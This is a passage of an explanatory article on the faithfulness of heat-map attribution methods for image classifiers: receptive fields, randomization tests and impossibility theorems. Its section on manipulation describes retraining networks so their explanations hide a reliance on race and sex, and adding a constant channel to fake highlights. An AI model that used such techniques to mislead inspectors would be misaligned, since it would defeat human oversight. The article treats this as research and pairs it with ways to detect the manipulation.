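If a channel responds to several patterns, such as wings and wheels, we can't tell from its exact contribution which one the network found. Late channels are often mixed in this way. Norrenbrock and colleagues found mixed features even in networks they had retrained to make the features readable, so channels in ordinary networks are unlikely to be less mixed.

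One remedy is to divide the score among learned concepts, as Fel and colleagues do, instead of channels. Methods such as matrix factorization and sparse autoencoders approximate the pooled features with a few concepts, which have directions $v_c$ and strengths $u_c$:

$$F^k = \sum_c u_c v_c^k + r^k,$$

where $r^k$ is the reconstruction error. Substituting this into a linear head gives

$$y - b = \sum_c u_c\Big(\sum_k w_k v_c^k\Big) + \sum_k w_k r^k.$$

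Each concept therefore has an exact contribution too. Suppose a wheel raises both of two channels by 1, a wing raises only the first by 1, and the head gives the channels weights of 2 and −1.5. An image with a wheel of strength 1 and a wing of strength 2 has pooled features (3, 1). Channel 1 contributes 6 and channel 2 contributes −1.5, while the wheel contributes 0.5 and the wing contributes 4. Both sets of contributions add up to 4.5. The linearity of the head is no basis for choosing between them, since the choice depends on whether the directions correspond to anything in the images. Someone has to look at the images that activate each channel or concept and judge what they have in common.

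The last term of the formula does not correspond to any concept. Its size depends on how closely the reconstruction error aligns with the class weights, so a moderate error can account for a large part of one class's score and almost none of another's. Norrenbrock and colleagues' sparse models avoid this term by computing the whole score from a few retrained features, but those features turned out to be mixed.

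### From map positions to places in the picture

In VGG-16, software enlarges a 14 by 14 map to 224 by 224 pixels, so each value covers a 16 by 16 pixel square. The neurons behind that value have a much larger receptive field, the area of the picture that can affect their output. Each 3 by 3 convolution extends this field by one position on each side in the layer below, and each pooling step doubles the distance in pixels between neighboring positions. By the last convolutional layer, the field is 196 by 196 pixels, about 150 times the area of the square and, for a neuron near the center, three quarters of the picture. In a ResNet-50, the receptive field at the last layer is larger than the whole picture.

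Pixels near the middle of this area usually have the most influence, so enlarging the map is a reasonable first guess. But it can be wrong, as in the masked VGG-16 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, where the bottom 54 rows of pixels were a "dead zone" that could not affect the score. The network was otherwise fairly normal, and its top class was correct for 66.5 percent of validation images, compared with 71.5 percent for the same network without the mask.

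To measure how strongly heat maps highlight the dead zone, they made two sets of 100 pictures, each picture showing two animals of the same kind, one above the other. For the first set, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. For the second, they used an image generator to draw both animals and cropped the result so that the lower one was mostly in the dead zone. They divided the L2 norm of the map within the dead zone by the L2 norm of the whole map. A map with the same value everywhere would score 49 percent.

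| Method | Joined photographs (%) | Generated pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A user who sees both animals highlighted would conclude that both supported the classification, although the network had no access to the lower one. Eigen-CAM predictably does worst because it uses only the activations and ignores the head. Ablation-CAM measures the effect of removing a channel but spreads that effect over the channel's whole map, so correct information about channels can still produce a wrong picture of regions.

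HiResCAM scores zero, as its guarantee for ignored positions requires, but its map is blank over the bottom 61 percent of the picture, while the dead zone covers only 24 percent. Pixels in the 82 rows between could still affect the score through neurons higher up in the grid, so a blank area on a heat map does not prove that the network ignored that part of the picture.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory covers heads with a single linear layer, and they argue that it is relevant because such heads have been the dominant choice since ResNet. But a ResNet averages each feature map before the linear layer, so its head can't ignore some positions and use others, and this error can't occur at its last layer. The map there shows exactly which positions contributed to the score, but late neurons have a wide view of the input, so each position may depend on the whole picture. Finding out whether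 the network used a particular region requires changing the pixels there and running the network again.

### Randomization tests

A heat map should at least depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of this. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones in steps, from the output toward the input, and compared the maps with the originals after each step. This took 17 steps for an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet. In the second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorized more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

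Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by the result of guided backpropagation, failed for the same reason. Grad-CAM passed because its maps changed with the weights and became more disconnected when the labels were random.

After several blocks of the network had been given random weights, people could still make out the bird in the pixel-level maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high for absolute values, but for signed values it dropped to zero almost immediately.

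One of the paper's measurements fits poorly with its conclusion that Grad-CAM passed. By SSIM, a measure of structural similarity between images, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may only reflect how smooth the enlarged maps are, but it means that whether Grad-CAM passes depends partly on the measure used.

Grad-CAM would also be unlikely to fail the weight test. Its channel weights come from the layers above the feature maps, and the test randomizes those layers first. In a ResNet, the channel weights are the final layer's weights divided by Z, so randomizing that layer must change the mixture of feature maps. A method that reversed the sign of every attribution would pass equally well. Passing therefore excludes only the possibility that the map is independent of the trained weights. It doesn't show that the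 network used the highlighted places, and Grad-CAM's maps for the masked VGG-16 show that it may not have. Adebayo and colleagues claim only that the tests can rule out methods for certain tasks. For example, a map that doesn't depend on the learned weights can't help anyone debug them.

Failing the randomization test is weaker evidence against a method when each picture contains a single object. A good explanation and a simple edge detector can both pick out that object's outline, so the maps may look similar before and after randomization. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used pictures with more than one object, where only one object determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed too. Its maps for the trained network focused on the relevant object and looked different from those for a random network.

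### Attributions as local approximations

Predicting other inputs raises a different problem, because a linear description can fit some changes well and others badly. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat attribution as fitting a linear function g to the model f over a chosen set of changes to the input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\;\ell(f, g, x_0, \xi).$$

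Here ξ is a random change, $\mathcal{Z}$ is the distribution it comes from (the "neighborhood"), and ℓ measures how far g is from f. They show that eight well-known methods solve this problem and differ only in the neighborhood and the measure of error:

| Method | Changes considered | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Noise of a fixed size | Slopes |
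| C-LIME | Noise of a fixed size | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Shrinking all features together very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Shrinking all features together by any amount, down to zero | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Setting one feature to zero | Change in output |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Setting random groups of features to zero, with different weights for the groups | Outputs |

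The head 3 ReLU(F − 1) shows why the neighborhood matters. At F = 2 its slope is 3, but its average slope between 0 and 2, which integrated gradients uses, is 1.5.

| F falls to | Actual fall in score | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from the average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

No single slope is right for both changes. Han and colleagues generalize this in their no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the largest error that the best linear function makes on any input. However well an explanation fits one neighborhood, its largest error in some other neighborhood is at least d. In the proof, this other neighborhood is the straight line from $x_0$ to the input where the explanation's error is largest.

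The new neighborhood may be far from anything the user cares about, so the theorem is a reason to specify which changes an explanation should cover, not to give up on linear explanations. The theorem also doesn't count against linear explanations when f is linear, because d is then zero. In a ResNet, f is linear in the pooled features, so the same weights are correct for every change in them.

Han and colleagues tested the idea on tables of numbers, including World Health Organization data on life expectancy with 20 features per country and year. They altered the features each method ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is right. The gradient and SmoothGrad did best when noise was added to the features. Occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were set to zero, so a test that deletes features favors methods built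 around deletion.

For continuous data, they recommend the gradient because it recovers the weights of a linear model, whereas gradient times input returns the weights multiplied by the input values. This difference isn't a defect, because gradient times input measures contribution rather than sensitivity. If the variable is the fraction of each feature that remains, $w_kF^k$ is the correct slope.

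Their framework leaves out Grad-CAM, which they group with guided backpropagation as independent of the model. That label contradicts the randomization tests. They base it on the argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) that adding the same function of the image to every class score changes the gradients of all the scores but none of the probabilities. The argument applies equally to the plain gradient of a class score, which their framework includes. If we take the head as f and the pooled features as its input, the framework also covers Grad-CAM's channel weights, which are the gradient of the head divided by Z, the number of spatial positions.

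### An impossibility theorem for nearby behavior

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a user can infer from an attribution how the model would respond if a feature changed. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and "linear". Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both properties.

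A head with one pooled feature shows the problem. With a baseline of zero, every complete method has to assign the feature the difference between the score at F and the score at zero. Consider two heads at F = 2:

$$y_1 = F, \qquad y_2 = 3F - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(F-1).$$

Both scores are 2 at F = 2 and 0 at F = 0, so the attribution is 2 in both cases. But a slight increase in F raises the first score and lowers the second, so the user can't tell from a positive attribution whether more of the feature would raise the score.

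The theorem makes this general under two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any way the user is considering near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet this condition.

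The user then has two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with the feature or that it falls, and tries to decide between them from the attribution. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favorable model. For every possible decision rule,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

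Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof leaves the model unchanged near the input and changes it further away until the attribution has any desired value, as the second head does between 0 and 1.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee for inferences such as "the attribution is zero, so the model ignores this feature". It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that these inferences usually fail. Bilodeau and colleagues also study a simple family of functions, $ax^n - x$ with a random coefficient a. They prove that the attribution at x = 1, with a suitable baseline, has the wrong sign for the slope in 25 to 50 percent of cases. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much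 better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image features were single pixels and Grad-CAM was not tested, so the experiments don't measure how well attributions for channels in late layers perform.

The theorem doesn't apply to a ResNet's head because the head violates the second assumption. The architecture allows only heads that are linear in the pooled features, which excludes the second head above. For nonlinear heads, gradient times activation is generally not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the gradient reliably detects whether a model responds to a sufficiently small change. In the example, the slopes are 1 and −1, so the gradient distinguishes the two heads. But for the second head, gradient times activation is −2, which implies that removing the feature will raise the score by 2, when removing it actually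 lowers the score by 2.

Running the model avoids the problem, provided the question is narrow enough. Suppose we want to know whether raising F by up to 0.05 ever changes the score by 0.01 or more, and we know that the slope is never steeper than 1. A change of 0.01 can't appear and vanish instantly, so the score must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of the range. Ten evaluations at random points would then have at least an 89 percent chance of detecting the change. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind, but the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would give a detection rate above 90 percent. Users also rarely know how steep a network can be.

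Knowledge about the model can replace some of these evaluations. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues from learning theory that a single explanation gives no tangible information about a complex model unless the user also knows that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. A ResNet's architecture shows that its head is linear, but users have to test for simplicity or stability when they explain VGG-16's head or any network as a function of its pixels.

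Generalizing from one network to another is harder still. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers strongly correlated features, which equally accurate models can rank in opposite orders. It proves that no single ranking of all the features can then be faithful to every model, and it includes a computer-checked version of the proof. An exact account of one classifier still holds, but the patterns that matter most in that classifier may not matter most in another trained on the same pictures.

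### Changing the explanation but not the predictions

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, deliberately trained networks to give misleading explanations. They took VGG19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 and continued training them with two goals:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F.$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, and the second is small when the heat maps look the way the manipulator wants. In one version, the maps had to highlight the border of every picture. In another, the maps for "African elephant" and "firetruck" had to swap places in pictures that contained both. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by only about 2 percent for the top class and 1 percent for the top five, and the manipulation also worked on held-out validation images. The methods it fooled included Grad-CAM, even though Grad-CAM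 had passed the randomization tests.

An outsider can also manipulate an explanation by altering only the image, without changing the network. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made barely visible changes to an image so that its heat map showed the text "this explanation was manipulated", while the network's output stayed nearly the same.

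The result for ResNet-50 is consistent with the linear account being exact. At the last layer, the map before its ReLU still adds up to the manipulated network's score minus the bias. The extra training changed what the feature maps contain, and neurons whose receptive fields cover the whole picture can respond to an elephant even from a position at the border. The map still correctly gives each position's contribution to the score, but the user is wrong to treat those positions as places in the picture.

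An even simpler manipulation is to add a channel that is always active in one corner and give it the same large weight for every class. Every class's map then highlights the corner, but the predictions don't change. This applies the argument of *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* to a linear head. Subtracting one class's map from another's removes the false highlight.

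That paper's conclusion that individual class scores and their gradients are meaningless on their own is too strong for an ordinary ResNet. The gradient of the training loss for the weight $w_{ck}$ is $(p_c - t_c)F^k$, where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ and $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the targets each sum to one, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes a channel's average weight over the classes, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it. A large component shared by all the classes' weights is unlikely to arise by accident, but someone who wanted to deceive could add one.

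Heo and colleagues describe such a reason. They trained a classifier to predict income, and its explanation showed that it relied on race and sex. After they manipulated the classifier, the explanation no longer showed either feature, and the accuracy was essentially the same. An inspector who saw only the explanations would miss the bias, but one who could run the classifier could change the entries for race and sex and see whether the prediction changed.

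### Finding candidates to test

Even if all of this is true, researchers can still use gradient-based attributions to choose which features to test by removal. A misleading attribution then adds only one extra run.

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on similar pictures but was right only 82 percent of the time on a test set with equal proportions of men and women in both professions. Grad-CAM heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was using gender. The researchers then counted the training pictures and found that 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90 percent. The evidence for the hypothesis that the maps suggested therefore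 came from the count and the retraining. This is one case chosen by the method's inventors, so it shows that such maps can help with debugging, but not how often they do.

Tests with people have had mixed results. Wong and colleagues' annotators predicted the network's preferences much better from a sparse final layer than from a dense one, so an explanation's length matters as well as its exactness. Fu and colleagues' participants did about equally well with Grad-CAM and the more accurate XGrad-CAM, so how easily people can read a map is a poor guide to how well the map predicts the network's behavior.

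Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here. A highlighted outline looks like a reason for the classification, even when an edge detector could have drawn it without using the network. Users can test the explanation by writing down what the map implies, for example that covering the hair will turn "nurse" into "doctor", before they run the network on the changed image.
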